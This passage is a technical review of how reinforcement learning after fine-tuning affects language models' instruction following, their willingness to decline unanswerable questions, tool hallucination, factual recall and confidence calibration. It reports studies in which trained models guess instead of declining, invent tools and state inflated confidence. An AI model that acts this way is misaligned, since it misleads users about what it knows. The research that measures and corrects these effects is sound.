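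They applied this stage to two models that had been through SFT. One was the 7-billion-parameter DeepSeek-R1-Distill-Qwen. The other was TULU 3 SFT, an open Llama-based model. Besides GSM8K, the tests include Omni-MATH, also in mathematics, and MMLU-Pro, a harder version of MMLU:

| Test | Distilled Qwen, before | After | TULU 3 SFT, before | After |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| IFEval | 59.9 | 75.6 | 68.4 | 84.5 |
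| GSM8K | 87.0 | 90.0 | 78.8 | 83.4 |
| Omni-MATH | 35.0 | 33.6 | 11.4 | 12.4 |
| MMLU-Pro | 54.3 | 54.8 | 36.4 | 36.0 |

IFEval scores rose by about 16 points in both models, with no general loss on other tests. Scores also rose on multi-turn conversations, which the training data didn't include. The added RL stage did better than the original developers' later training stages, which used a much larger set of preference data and brought TULU 3 to 79.7% on IFEval.

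Ren, He and colleagues (2025), in *Beyond the Trade-off*, removed the need for a stronger model as judge. They add constraints to an instruction one at a time and let the model answer at each step. They treat the answer written after constraint *k* was added as satisfying it, and the previous answer as failing it. A small classifier trained on these pairs scores answers on constraints that a program can't check. With this reward, the same distilled Qwen model rose from 61.7% to 71.7% on IFEval, under slightly more lenient scoring. Its average on six general tests stayed at 52.0%, though it lost 1.3 and 2.7 points on two years of AIME problems. The training mix included about 6,400 mathematics and science problems to protect reasoning, so the result doesn't show that a compliance reward is harmless by itself.

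Training only on instructions with checkable constraints can harm mathematical reasoning. When Wei and colleagues trained base models this way, the models increasingly opened their replies to mathematics problems with an answer instead of a derivation, and they solved fewer AIME problems in up to 32 attempts. A reward for form alone gives no credit for working a problem out, just as a reward for correct answers alone gives no credit for following instructions. Forcing the replies to open with step-by-step reasoning restored some of the lost success, which suggests that the models had mostly changed how they began their replies.

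Neither order of the two RL stages solved the problem. When RL on mathematics came before RL on instruction following, accuracy in mathematics fell sharply. A strong KL penalty largely prevented the fall but gave the smallest gains in instruction following. When instruction following came first, the mathematics stage ran short of useful problems, meaning those to which the model gave both right and wrong answers. Their share fell from 33.6% to 1.6% within 20 steps.

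*Soft-SVeRL* (2026), by contrast, reports gains in mathematics after training Cohere's Command R7B only on instruction-following prompts, with a language model scoring each answer against a checklist. IFEval scores improved substantially, and mathematics scores rose by 2.0 to 2.6 points on MATH500 and about 4 points on the 2024 AIME. A checklist can reward an answer's content as well as its form, which may be why this model kept working through problems. A model's earlier training may also matter, since in every case where compliance rewards did little or no harm to mathematics, the model already had instruction or reasoning training.

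Rewarding one ability at a time also leaves few answers that both solve the problem and follow the instructions. Wei and colleagues found that 9.4% of the base model's answers on MathIF did both, compared with 11.8% after RL on mathematics and 14.8% after RL on instructions. A more direct approach would add constraints to mathematics problems during training and give the full reward only to answers that are correct and meet the constraints.

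## Answering questions that should be declined

Some questions have no definite answer because they leave out a necessary fact or assume something false. Others have an answer the model doesn't know. In both cases, declining is usually better than inventing an answer, which researchers call hallucination. But RL on mathematics usually gives a model no more credit for writing "I don't know" than for a wrong answer. RL can eliminate the habit of declining as completely as SFT does, but changing the reward or the training questions can restore it.

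### When guessing pays

Suppose a right answer earns 1, while a wrong answer or a refusal earns 0. If a guess is right with probability *p*, guessing earns *p* on average and declining earns nothing, so guessing is better however small *p* is. If a wrong answer instead costs *c*, the average reward for guessing is

$$p-c(1-p)$$

which is positive only when

$$p>\frac{c}{1+c}$$

With *c* = 1, guessing has a positive expected reward only when the guess has more than a 50% chance of being right. A guess with a 30% chance of being right loses 0.4 on average, and one with a 60% chance gains 0.2. Raising *c* to 3 moves the threshold to 75%.

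GRPO applies this rule through its advantages. Suppose a model responds to a question five times, with one right answer, two wrong answers and two refusals. A 1-or-0 reward gives the right answer an advantage of +2 and the other four responses −0.5 each, so training discourages refusals as strongly as errors. If wrong answers earn −1 and refusals still earn 0, the right answer gets +1.60, each refusal +0.27 and each wrong answer −1.07. Refusals now have a positive advantage because wrong answers outnumber right ones. Giving refusals −1 as well would restore the original advantages, since only differences in reward within the group matter.

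A 1-or-0 correctness reward is always zero on a question with no right answer, so training on that question doesn't change the model. The tendency to guess must therefore come from training on answerable questions and carry over to unanswerable ones. A training set with only answerable questions never rewards declining.

### Unanswerable mathematics problems

Shi, Zhao and Song (2025), in *The Hallucination Tax of Reinforcement Finetuning*, measured this effect in mathematics. They had OpenAI's o3-mini make competition problems unanswerable by deleting a key fact, making one vague, adding an impossible condition, asking about something the problem never mentions, or removing the question.

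In one original problem, someone writes consecutive whole numbers starting with 1 on a blackboard and erases one of them. The remaining numbers average 35 7/17, so the erased number must be 7. If the problem doesn't give the starting number, other answers also fit, such as erasing 37 from the numbers 27 to 44. A model trained with ordinary RL assumed there were 18 numbers and answered 37.

The researchers checked a sample of o3-mini's rewrites by hand and judged 87% of them to be properly unanswerable. They used PPO to train four models on about 40,000 answerable problems. Each problem came with an instruction to write "I don't know" if the model didn't know the answer.

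Refusal rates fell for every model on all three sets of unanswerable questions, in some cases by more than 80% of their original value. On UMWP, a set of mathematical word problems, Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct declined 30% of the unanswerable questions before RL and 8% afterwards. The models' average refusal rates started at about 20% or less, so a large relative fall could be a modest number of percentage points.

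Shi and colleagues then replaced 10% of the training problems with unanswerable ones and gave a reward of 1 for declining those. The table compares ordinary RL with RL on this mixture. SelfAware contains unanswerable factual questions, such as where all aliens live, and accuracy is the average over five sets of answerable mathematics problems:

| Model | UMWP refusals, RL / mixture | SelfAware refusals, RL / mixture | Accuracy, RL / mixture |
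|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen2.5-7B | 1 / 81 | 1 / 94 | 52.8 / 50.0 |
| Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct | 8 / 85 | 9 / 99 | 53.4 / 49.8 |
| Qwen2.5-Math-1.5B | 0 / 4 | 16 / 35 | 49.4 / 47.2 |
| Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct | 0 / 79 | 1 / 70 | 33.8 / 31.8 |

The mixture restored refusals in three of the four models but lowered average accuracy by two to four points. On AMC 23, a set of 40 competition problems, the three Qwen models each lost 7 to 10 points. The small mathematics model needed more unanswerable problems, and its average refusal rate reached about 90% when they made up 30% of the mixture. At 50%, Qwen2.5-7B's average accuracy was about 10 points lower than with ordinary RL.

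The mixture works without penalizing wrong answers. If a model assigns probability *u* to a problem being unanswerable and probability *p* to its guess being correct, declining earns *u* on average and guessing earns *p*, so it should decline whenever *u* exceeds *p*. This rewards the model for recognizing defective questions, but not for declining answerable ones it can't solve.

The SelfAware results may also overstate the models' judgment. A model that declined every factual question would score 100% on this measure, and all five accuracy tests are in mathematics, so they would not detect this. Shi and colleagues ran no SFT control, so their study measures only the effect of RL.

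### SFT and RL on factual questions

*TruthRL* (Wei, Yang and colleagues, 2025) compared SFT and GRPO on factual questions, starting from the same models. One version of SFT trained on the correct answers, and another used "I don't know" as the example answer whenever none of the model's 256 sampled answers was right. One version of GRPO used a right-or-wrong reward, and another gave 1 for a right answer, 0 for declining and −1 for a wrong answer.

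These are average percentages over four sets of questions, which the models answered without looking anything up:

| Training | Qwen2.5-7B: right / wrong / declined | Llama 3.1 8B: right / wrong / declined |
|---|---|---|
| None | 22.7 / 61.4 / 15.9 | 32.1 / 53.1 / 14.8 |
| SFT | 21.3 / 78.7 / 0.0 | 24.8 / 75.2 / 0.0 |
| GRPO, right-or-wrong reward | 28.6 / 70.6 / 0.8 | 36.7 / 63.3 / 0.0 |
| SFT with "I don't know" | 9.8 / 11.3 / 78.9 | 19.9 / 33.5 / 46.6 |
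| GRPO, three-way reward | 18.6 / 12.9 / 68.5 | 31.0 / 20.5 / 48.5 |

Declining questions is one of the clearest cases in which RL loses as much of a prior ability as SFT. Both methods reduced refusals from about 15% to almost zero. RL was still the better method overall because it gave more right answers and fewer wrong ones. The tie in refusals also partly reflects a floor, since refusals cannot fall below zero. When the models could read retrieved documents, SFT again eliminated refusals and RL left at most 2%.

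With the three-way reward, the models gave far fewer wrong answers. Since *c* is 1 here, a perfectly calibrated model, one that accurately judged its chances of being right, would answer only when it was more likely right than wrong. After training, the two models were right on about 60% of the questions they answered, up from 27% for Qwen and 38% for Llama. But on Natural Questions, a set of real search queries, Qwen still gave slightly more wrong answers than right ones.

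But the share of right answers was 10 points lower for Qwen and almost 6 points lower for Llama than with the right-or-wrong reward. Some of the extra refusals must have been on questions the model could have answered. A developer might reasonably prefer the right-or-wrong reward for a quiz program, but probably not for a medical assistant.

SFT with "I don't know" examples also taught the model to decline, but less precisely than RL with the three-way reward. On Llama, its rate of right answers was 11 points lower than RL's, and its rate of wrong answers was 13 points higher.

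*KARL* (2026) likewise found that with a right-or-wrong reward, accuracy rose, even on unfamiliar question sets, but the model stopped declining questions altogether. *TIAR* (Pan, Zhao and colleagues, 2026) adjusts the credit for declining according to how confident the model seems from its sampled answers. This method outperformed a fixed three-way reward on only 17 of 31 test sets, but it did not lower accuracy.

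### SFT that made a model reject true theorems

In a study of false theorems, RL repaired the damage that SFT had caused. Zouak, Boukhalfa and colleagues (2026), in *Counterexample Generation via Per-Theorem Symbolic Verifiers*, removed one condition at a time from undergraduate theorems and kept 4,707 of the resulting false statements. The model had to disprove each statement with a counterexample, which a short program checked. It could write NONE if it didn't find one.

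Qwen3-4B went through SFT on 1,000 counterexamples, then GRPO from that checkpoint with one of two rewards. The outcome-only reward gave 1 if the statement's conclusion failed for the proposed example, 0 if it held or if the model answered NONE, and −1 if the program couldn't read the example. The partial-credit reward gave some credit for each condition the example satisfied and subtracted 0.30 for an answer of NONE.

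Every training statement was false. To see whether the models could still recognize true ones, the group tested them on 347 true theorems, first with the training prompt and then with an explicit question about whether the theorem was true. The table shows percentages from one training run:

| Training | Statements disproved | True theorems recognized, training prompt | True theorems recognized, explicit question |
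|---|---|---|---|
| None | 30 | 27 | 36 |
| SFT | 35 | 0 | 21 |
| SFT, then RL with partial credit | 50 | 34 | 73 |
| SFT, then RL with outcome only | 50 | 65 | 84 |

After SFT, the model never recognized a true theorem under the training prompt in four runs. It had learned to write something that looked like a counterexample whether or not one existed. Over the same four runs, RL with the outcome-only reward raised recognition to 66% on average, and RL with partial credit raised it to 33%. Since both started from the same SFT checkpoint and used the same statements, the reward's design caused the difference.

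Zouak and colleagues attribute this to partial credit. A failed counterexample that satisfied all the remaining conditions received 0.35, whereas answering NONE received −0.20, so the model did better by always attempting a counterexample. But the partial-credit reward also penalized NONE directly, and the experiment doesn't separate the effect of the penalty from that of partial credit.

The outcome-only reward gave the model no credit for declining. NONE scored the same as a readable wrong answer, so by the earlier calculation the reward should still favor guessing. The model may have learned to decline anyway because unreadable examples were penalized. After SFT, the program couldn't read 18% of the model's examples, so on a hard statement an attempt could be more likely to lose a point than to gain one. The model also overused NONE slightly, writing it for 10% of the false statements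 in the test.

The experiment doesn't show that RL alone would have preserved the ability, because RL always followed SFT. The untrained model's scores are also misleadingly low. On the explicit question, it ran out of space before reaching a verdict in 62% of cases and called only 2.6% of the true theorems false. Part of RL's effect may therefore have been to teach the model to finish its answers.

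### What AbstentionBench measured

*AbstentionBench* (Kirichenko, Ibrahim and colleagues, 2025) tested declining more broadly, with over 35,000 unanswerable questions from 20 datasets. Some questions rest on false assumptions or lack necessary details, and others concern unsolved problems or events too recent for the model to know about. The main measure is recall, the share of these questions on which the model declines or points out the problem. A language model judged the replies and agreed with human judgments 88% of the time.

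The study's best-known finding is that reasoning training reduces recall by an average of 24 percentage points. This figure comes from two models trained by SFT on written reasoning, so it isn't evidence about RL. The distilled version of Llama 3.3 70B had a recall of 46%, compared with 66% for the original, and s1.1 had 43%, compared with 71% for Qwen2.5 32B.

The evidence about RL comes from Tülu 3, whose developers released a checkpoint after each training stage. After SFT, they used direct preference optimization (DPO), which trains on pairs of better and worse answers, and then RLVR on mathematics and checkable instructions:

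| Checkpoint | 8B: accuracy | 8B: recall | 70B: accuracy | 70B: recall |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| After SFT | 65 | 43 | 70 | 57 |
| After DPO | 74 | 53 | 79 | 67 |
| After RLVR | 75 | 51 | 79 | 66 |

RL lowered recall by one or two points, far less than the 20 and 28 points that the SFT-trained reasoning models lost. But the RL stage also barely changed accuracy, so the comparison provides little evidence of how much recall would fall if RL improved accuracy more.

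The reasoning models often expressed doubt while working on a problem but still gave a definite answer. *Answering the Unanswerable Is to Err Knowingly (2025)* similarly found that reasoning models internally represent whether a problem is solvable but don't act on it. In Kirichenko and colleagues' tests, both reasoning and ordinary models declined more unanswerable questions when given a detailed instruction to do so. Prompting could therefore recover at least part of the lost behavior.

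### Invented tool calls

A model that uses software tools should also recognize when it lacks the right one. Yin, Sha and colleagues (2025), in *The Reasoning Trap*, wrote requests that each required one of 296 tools, such as a request for the current time in a particular village. They then gave the model either no tools or a single irrelevant one, and counted how often it invented a tool or misused the one it had. The last column is the model's reward on ordinary tool tasks:

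| Model | Failures with no tool (%) | Failures with an irrelevant tool (%) | Reward |
|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct | 34.8 | 54.7 | 0.22 |
| After RL without written reasoning | 41.4 | 63.6 | 0.28 |
| After RL with written reasoning | 90.2 | 100.0 | 0.45 |
| DeepSeek-R1-Distill-Qwen-7B | 74.3 | 78.7 | – |

Yin and colleagues conclude that the reasoning, more than RL itself, causes the failures. The distilled model supports this, since it learned to reason through SFT and also failed often. However, the RL run with reasoning raised the reward by 0.23 and the run without it by only 0.06, so the second model may have kept its caution partly because it learned less. A fairer comparison would use checkpoints with the same reward.

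Switching reasoning on and off in one model avoids this problem. With an irrelevant tool available, Qwen3-8B failed on 36.2% of requests without reasoning and 56.8% with it. With no tool, the failure rates were 4.1% without reasoning and 5.4% with it. As with instruction following, reasoning at answer time can cause failures by itself, but these increases are much smaller than the increase after RL.

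RL on GSM8K, which involves no tools, also made failures more common. After this training, the model's internal representations of mathematics problems stayed above 0.9 on the similarity scale, where 1 means no change, while those of tool requests fell below 0.75 in the early and middle layers. This fits the earlier point that a model can stay close to the original model on the training task and still change on other prompts.

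Telling the tool-trained model not to use tools it hadn't been given barely lowered its failure rate when no tool was available, from 90.2% to 87.5%. DPO on examples of honest refusals and correct tool calls lowered the rate to 55.8%, but the reward on ordinary tool tasks fell from 0.45 to 0.34. No SFT run used the same tool tasks, so these results measure RL alone.

### Wrong answers in released reasoning models

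In 2025, OpenAI reported that its reasoning model o3 hallucinated more than the earlier o1. Comparing products can't isolate the effect of RL, because the developer may have changed the data, the rewards and much else between them. *Hallucination Across the Reasoning Lifecycle (2026)* makes the same objection to comparisons between open models.

Yao, Liu and colleagues (2025), in *Are Reasoning Models More Prone to Hallucination?*, grouped open reasoning models by how their developers had trained them. They compared each with a related model without reasoning training, usually the one it started from, on the factual tests SimpleQA and TriviaQA. Some of their results, as the percentage of right answers before and after:

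| Model | Training | SimpleQA | TriviaQA |
|---|---|---|---|
| DeepSeek-R1 | SFT and RL | 23.8 → 28.5 | 76.8 → 79.0 |
| MiMo-7B-RL-Zero | RL | 4.9 → 1.8 | 45.4 → 15.5 |
| DAPO-Qwen-32B | RL | 9.7 → 5.9 | 64.1 → 58.5 |
| DeepSeek-R1-Distill-Qwen-32B | SFT | 9.7 → 7.4 | 64.1 → 63.0 |
| DeepSeek-R1-Distill-Llama-8B | SFT | 7.2 → 3.9 | 63.2 → 47.2 |

All four models trained with SFT and then RL improved on both tests, while most of the others got worse on at least one. But one of the four, Qwen3-32B, was compared with the same model with reasoning switched off, so its improvement shows the effect of reasoning, not training.

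DAPO-Qwen-32B, trained with RL, and the distilled Qwen model, trained with SFT, both started from Qwen2.5-32B. The RL model lost more on both tests. This is the closest thing to a direct comparison in the study, but different groups trained the two models on different data.

The choice of test can also reverse the result. *The Hallucination Dilemma* (Li and Ng, 2025) compared six pairs of models on three other hallucination tests. The reasoning models, including DeepSeek-R1, hallucinated more, although R1 had improved on both of Yao and colleagues' tests. Li and Ng attribute the increase to RL, but four of their six reasoning models were trained by SFT to copy R1's reasoning. When R1 wrongly answered questions that the related DeepSeek-V3 had answered correctly, most of the errors came from faulty reasoning steps.

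A wrong answer doesn't prove that a model has lost a fact. Yao and colleagues found that models trained by RL alone tended to repeat the same flawed line of thought or give a final answer that didn't match their reasoning. A model can do either while still storing the fact.

### RL and factual recall

RL can improve a model's recall of facts when the reward depends on recalling them. Yang, Zang and colleagues (2026), in *Beyond Reasoning*, trained three models on factual questions with a right-or-wrong reward and no written reasoning. They removed any test question about a fact that also appeared in training. For Llama 3.1 8B, GRPO raised accuracy on Natural Questions from 30.2% to 46.4%, while SFT left it at 29.5%. Repeated SFT on the model's own correct answers raised it to 36.7%.

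Part of such a gain could come from guessing more often, since accuracy doesn't distinguish a wrong answer from a refusal. But guessing can't easily explain which answers improved. Yang and colleagues looked at questions the model had got wrong before RL, but for which 9 to 16 of 128 sampled answers were right. A random draw from the original model's answers would be right about 10% of the time, yet after RL the model's most likely answer was right on about 52% of these questions.

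The original models could usually produce the same facts within 256 attempts. RL therefore mostly made stored facts easier to recall, as it does with solutions to mathematics problems. It didn't help on SimpleQA, where the models almost never produced a right answer for the reward to reinforce.

In *Reinforcement Learning Improves Traversal of Parametric Knowledge in LLMs*, Zhang, Kaniselvan and colleagues (2025) likewise found that reasoning models recalled more facts than their ordinary counterparts. Prompts that guided the ordinary models step by step through related knowledge closed most of the gap, so those models stored the facts but often failed to retrieve them.

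SFT on new facts can make a model worse at recalling old ones. Kaplan, Gekhman and colleagues (2026), in *Why Fine-Tuning Encourages Hallucinations and How to Fix It*, trained Qwen2.5-1.5B on 8,000 facts it already knew and 8,000 it didn't. Its accuracy on other facts it had known before training peaked at 93%, then fell by about 15 points as it learned the new ones. When the training set contained only known facts, accuracy stayed at about 96%, so the model forgot because it was learning new facts, not just because it was practicing how to answer questions.

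Forgetting depended on how closely the new facts resembled the old ones. Facts about invented places with realistic names caused forgetting, while even a million facts about random identifiers caused almost none. Penalizing the model for diverging from a copy saved before it learned the new facts cut forgetting to about 2 points, with almost no effect on learning.

Ordinary RL largely avoids this kind of interference with stored knowledge because it can't teach a fact that the model never produces. But with a right-or-wrong reward, a model can still stop declining questions it doesn't know the answer to, even if its recall improves.

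## Overconfidence after correctness rewards

Even when a model answers a question it may get wrong, it can report low confidence so that the user knows to doubt the answer. RL with a right-or-wrong reward usually leaves models far too confident for this to be useful. In the few direct comparisons, SFT produced much better-calibrated models than RL, although calibration was mostly already poor before RL, which failed to fix it.

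### How researchers measure calibration

A model is calibrated if its confidence matches how often it is right, so that about 80% of its answers with 80% confidence are correct. The usual measure is expected calibration error (ECE). Researchers sort answers into bins by confidence, find the gap between average confidence and accuracy in each bin, and average the gaps:

$$\text{ECE}=\sum_m \frac{n_m}{N}\,\big|\text{accuracy}_m-\text{confidence}_m\big|$$

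Here *n_m* is the number of answers in bin *m* and *N* is the total. Suppose a model gives 60 answers with confidence 0.9, of which 45 are right, and 40 answers with confidence 0.6, of which 20 are right. The gaps between confidence and accuracy are 0.15 and 0.10, so the ECE is 0.6 × 0.15 + 0.4 × 0.10 = 0.13.

ECE can improve while confidence stays the same. If a model is always 100% confident and its accuracy rises from 50% to 70%, its ECE falls from 0.5 to 0.3, but its confidence still doesn't show which answers are wrong. Many studies therefore also report AUROC, the chance that a randomly chosen right answer has higher confidence than a randomly chosen wrong one. A value of 1 means confidence separates right from wrong answers perfectly, and 0.5 means it does no better than chance.

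Researchers can measure a model's confidence from its token probabilities, such as the probability it gives to the letter B in a multiple-choice test. They can also ask the model to state its confidence as a number. These two measures can differ. For example, a model might give an answer token a probability of 0.999 and then write that it is 80% sure. A third, slower method is to sample many answers to the same question and count how often they agree.

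### Why a correctness reward leads to overconfidence

Suppose that on one kind of question, a model's first choice is right 60% of the time and its second choice is right the other 40%. If it gives its first choice with probability *q*, its average reward is

$$0.6q+0.4(1-q)=0.4+0.2q$$

If *q* is 0.6, matching the model's real chance of being right, its average reward is 0.52, but always giving its first choice would raise that to 0.60. RL therefore pushes *q* towards 1, and anyone who reads *q* as confidence will think the model is certain of answers that are right only 60% of the time.

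SFT on the correct answers to the same questions has its lowest average loss, 0.67, at *q* = 0.6. The loss is 0.70 at *q* = 0.7 and infinite at *q* = 1. In *Trained on Tokens, Calibrated on Concepts*, Nakkiran, Bradley and colleagues (2025) prove more generally that a model is perfectly calibrated exactly when no rule for adjusting its confidence would reduce this kind of loss. They therefore expect pretraining and SFT to produce calibration as a by-product, provided the model can predict its own answer before it starts writing.

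Their experiments mostly agreed. Pretrained models were well calibrated when they answered directly, with confidence measured by the agreement among 50 sampled answers. The same models became poorly calibrated on mathematics when they reasoned step by step, without any further training. Long reasoning can therefore worsen calibration even without RL.

Under a correctness reward, a policy that divides its probability among several right answers earns just as much as one that puts it all on a single right answer. The reward therefore allows a policy to concentrate on one answer but doesn't require it, although *Decoupling Reasoning and Confidence* (Ma, Wen and colleagues, 2026) argues that the best policy always does so. In practice, long RL runs often do concentrate probability this way, as the loss of pass@*k* coverage showed.

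A wrong answer receives a correctness reward of 0, the same as a refusal, whether the model says it is 55% or 100% sure. The reward therefore never corrects overconfidence in a wrong answer, and stated confidence can change as a side effect of learning to solve problems.

### Confidence and accuracy on mathematics

Ma and colleagues trained Qwen3-8B with GRPO on mathematics for about 120 steps. On AIME 2024, its average confidence rose from about 0.88 to above 0.98. The table gives results before and after training, for AIME 2024 and for the average of five mathematics tests:

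| Test and source of confidence | Accuracy | ECE | AUROC |
|---|---|---|---|
| AIME 2024, token probabilities | 27.5 → 42.5 | 0.461 → 0.370 | 0.750 → 0.736 |
| AIME 2024, stated | 25.8 → 40.0 | 0.534 → 0.515 | 0.674 → 0.556 |
| Five tests, token probabilities | 49.0 → 60.4 | 0.311 → 0.248 | 0.796 → 0.749 |
| Five tests, stated | 46.4 → 57.4 | 0.435 → 0.372 | 0.609 → 0.532 |

ECE fell in every row because accuracy rose more than confidence did. AUROC also fell in every row, so confidence became a poorer guide to which answers were wrong. AUROC for stated confidence ended close to chance.

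The sizes of these changes are uncertain because the published figures are inconsistent. The gap between average confidence and accuracy can't exceed ECE, so a confidence of 0.98 with an accuracy of 42.5% implies an ECE of at least 0.55, not the published 0.370. The paper also reports a measure that counts only the bins where the model is overconfident. This measure can't exceed ECE by definition, but on AIME 2024 it rose from 0.431 to 0.505.

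Fan, Gao and colleagues (2026), in *Beyond Verbalized Confidence*, got a more favorable result from the same starting model and training set. Over three GRPO runs, average accuracy on seven mathematics tests rose from 43.9% to 70.6%, and the ECE of stated confidence fell from 0.47 to 0.20. AUROC rose from 0.64 to 0.78, which higher accuracy alone can't explain. Models trained only on code had an ECE of 0.34 on mathematics, also lower than the starting model's. RL on correctness therefore doesn't always make confidence less informative, and the outcome may depend on the training settings and on how researchers ask the model for its confidence.

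### Calibration outside the training task

Damani, Puri and colleagues (2025), in *Beyond Binary Rewards*, tested whether RL harms calibration on unrelated questions. They trained the pretrained model Qwen2.5-7B with GRPO in two separate runs, one on 20,000 HotpotQA questions and the other on 15,000 math problems. Each HotpotQA question requires facts from two paragraphs, and the researchers removed one or both paragraphs from two-thirds of the training examples so that the model often lacked the information it needed.

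They compared ordinary RL with a version that also rewards accurate confidence through a Brier score, a standard measure of how good a probability forecast is. The last two columns are averages over six other tests for the HotpotQA models and five for the mathematics models:

| Trained on | Training | Accuracy, same task | ECE, same task | Accuracy, other tests | ECE, other tests |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
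| HotpotQA | none | 39.7 | 0.53 | 53.3 | 0.40 |
| HotpotQA | ordinary RL | 63.0 | 0.37 | 53.9 | 0.46 |
| HotpotQA | RL with Brier score | 62.1 | 0.03 | 56.2 | 0.21 |
| Mathematics | none | 56.1 | 0.39 | 47.8 | 0.45 |
| Mathematics | ordinary RL | 72.9 | 0.26 | 52.5 | 0.49 |
| Mathematics | RL with Brier score | 72.7 | 0.10 | 50.9 | 0.25 |

Ordinary RL lowered ECE on the trained task, where accuracy rose sharply, but raised ECE on other tasks. After training on HotpotQA, the model almost always stated a confidence between 85% and 100%. On other tests, only about 30% of the answers it gave with 80% to 90% confidence were right. It looked well calibrated on CommonsenseQA, a multiple-choice test of common sense, only because its accuracy there, about 90%, happened to match its usual confidence.

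The evidence that RL damaged existing calibration is weaker than it appears in the table. ECE rose by only 0.06 and 0.04, and calibration was already poor before RL. When Damani and colleagues repeated the HotpotQA experiment with two other models, ECE on the other tests stayed at 0.48 for OLMo-2-7B-Instruct and rose from 0.28 to 0.29 for Qwen3-8B.

The researchers also asked for confidence differently before and after training. The original model gave a number as part of its reply, while the RL model completed a sentence added after its answer. When they instead told the HotpotQA model to analyze its uncertainty first, its ECE on the other tests fell from 0.46 to 0.39, about the same as before RL. At least part of the apparent loss therefore depends on the prompt. These experiments did not include an SFT run for comparison.

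### Adding a Brier score to the reward

In the second version of RL, the model states a confidence *q* with each answer and earns

$$R=c-(q-c)^2$$

where *c* is 1 for a right answer and 0 for a wrong one. The squared term is the Brier score. Suppose a model gets a question right 60% of the time. If it states 0.6, it earns 0.84 when right and −0.36 when wrong, an average of 0.36. If it states 1.0, it earns 1 when right and −1 when wrong, an average of 0.20. Stating 0.5 earns 0.35, so too little confidence also costs something.

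A model that is right with probability *p* gets the highest average reward, *p*², by stating *p* as its confidence. Since *p*² rises with *p*, the model can't increase this reward by choosing an answer that is less likely to be right.

Other calibration rewards can encourage wrong answers. When Damani and colleagues rewarded calibration alone, the model learned to give empty or trivial answers with zero confidence, and its accuracy fell to zero. The same thing happened in a guessing game when they replaced the Brier score with a logarithmic one, whose penalties have no upper limit. On HotpotQA, the logarithmic score caused no collapse, but accuracy was 2.6 points lower than with the Brier score.

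Other groups have found that the Brier reward can lower accuracy. In Ma and colleagues' comparison, a model trained with it scored 32.8% on AIME 2024, while one trained with ordinary GRPO scored 40.0%. Both models had to state their confidence. Across Fan and colleagues' three runs, the Brier reward lowered scores by 2.4 points on mathematics and 2.8 on coding. In Damani and colleagues' own experiments, it lowered scores on the trained tasks by less than one point.

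The *p*² formula may explain why performance suffers most on difficult tests. Raising the success rate on a problem from 10% to 20% adds 0.10 to the average correctness reward but only 0.03 to the combined reward, so training rewards improvement less on problems the model rarely solves. It rewards improvement on easy problems more than the correctness reward alone does, and on MATH-500 the model trained with the Brier reward scored 90.2%, against 88.0% for GRPO.

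Ma and colleagues instead blame a conflict between accuracy and calibration. When a model is overconfident, updates that make right answers more likely also tend to raise its confidence, while better calibration requires lowering it. They therefore reward the answer and the confidence separately, applying each reward only to the corresponding part of the text. In their tests, this method matched GRPO's accuracy and cut average ECE to 0.128. Fan and colleagues tried the same method and got an ECE of 0.217 on mathematics, slightly worse than GRPO's 0.199.

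GRPO can also make a model overconfident when the reward itself favors honest confidence. Bereket and Leskovec (2025), in *Uncalibrated Reasoning*, showed that dividing advantages by the group's standard deviation makes predictions of chance events overconfident, while leaving out the division keeps them calibrated. For example, an event might happen 80% of the time, with half the answers in a group giving it a probability of 0.8 and the other half 0.95. Under a logarithmic reward, the honest answer of 0.8 earns more on average, because 0.95 incurs a heavy penalty when the event doesn't happen.

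After the division, the better prediction in each group gets an advantage of +1 and the worse one gets −1, however large the difference between them. The prediction of 0.95 is the better one 80% of the time, so its average advantage is +0.6, and the model learns to be overconfident. *AlphaBet* (2026), a paper on forecasting, adds that the division can also make predictions too cautious or shift probability between outcomes. Damani and colleagues left the division out.

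Even with a suitable reward, stated confidence contains random error because, as Fan and colleagues point out, the model samples the number as it does any other text. If the best value to report is 0.6 and the model writes 0.5 half the time and 0.7 the other half, its average squared error rises by 0.01. Models avoid this error by settling on a few numbers, but right and wrong answers then often share the same one. In mathematics, the models trained to state their confidence used so few values that a user could choose among only 15 to 22 thresholds for accepting an answer.

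The probabilities the models assigned to different confidence numbers carried more information about correctness than the single number sampled. When Fan and colleagues replaced that number with the probability-weighted average of all the numbers the model could have written, the GRPO model's AUROC on mathematics rose from 0.78 to 0.86 without further training. Their own method measures confidence by the relative probability of two reserved tokens, which training can adjust directly. On the half of the mathematics questions where its confidence was highest, the model trained with this method was right 98.6% of the time, compared with 92.7% for GRPO.

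*Calibrating LLMs with Semantic-level Reward* (2026) rewards right answers for agreeing with the other sampled answers and wrong ones for disagreeing, so that agreement becomes a better sign of correctness. The method doesn't use confidence scores stated by the model.

### Calibration after SFT and after RL

Concern about post-training and calibration predates RLVR. In 2023, OpenAI's "GPT-4 Technical Report" compared the model's calibration on part of MMLU before and after post-training. The pretrained model's answer probabilities were almost perfectly calibrated, with an ECE of 0.007, but post-training raised the ECE to 0.074. OpenAI had used both SFT and RL on human preferences, so the comparison doesn't show which of them caused the increase.

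A year earlier, Kadavath, Conerly and colleagues (2022), in *Language Models (Mostly) Know What They Know*, had found that models trained by RL on human preferences looked badly calibrated, but that raising the temperature to 2.5 largely fixed this. With two options, this changes probabilities of 0.99 and 0.01 to 0.86 and 0.14. Since the same temperature worked on several tests, RL seems to have exaggerated the models' confidence without destroying the information in it. They warned that more intensive RL might do damage that this adjustment couldn't repair.

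Nakkiran and colleagues compared three versions of Mistral-7B. The pretrained and SFT versions were better calibrated than the version trained with SFT and then DPO. This fits their theory, but DPO isn't RL with a correctness reward.

Direct comparisons of SFT with GRPO are few. Xie, Liu and Yao (2026), in *Know When You're Wrong*, trained Qwen3-4B-Instruct by both methods on the same data, which covered seven tasks in reading, common sense, factual recall and arithmetic. They took confidence from the probabilities of the answer labels or, for open questions, from the probability of "Yes" when they asked the model whether its answer was correct:

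| Training | Accuracy | ECE | AUROC |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 78.2 | 0.163 | 0.806 |
| SFT | 82.0 | 0.034 | 0.879 |
| GRPO | 80.6 | 0.135 | 0.809 |

Xie and colleagues conclude that GRPO degrades confidence, but on average neither measure got worse in this experiment. The model's developer had already trained it with RL, so the results show that SFT can repair poor calibration and that more RL mostly doesn't. The training data also included questions about whether the model's own answers were right, and all seven tests used tasks the model had been trained on. SFT therefore trained the model directly on what the researchers measured.

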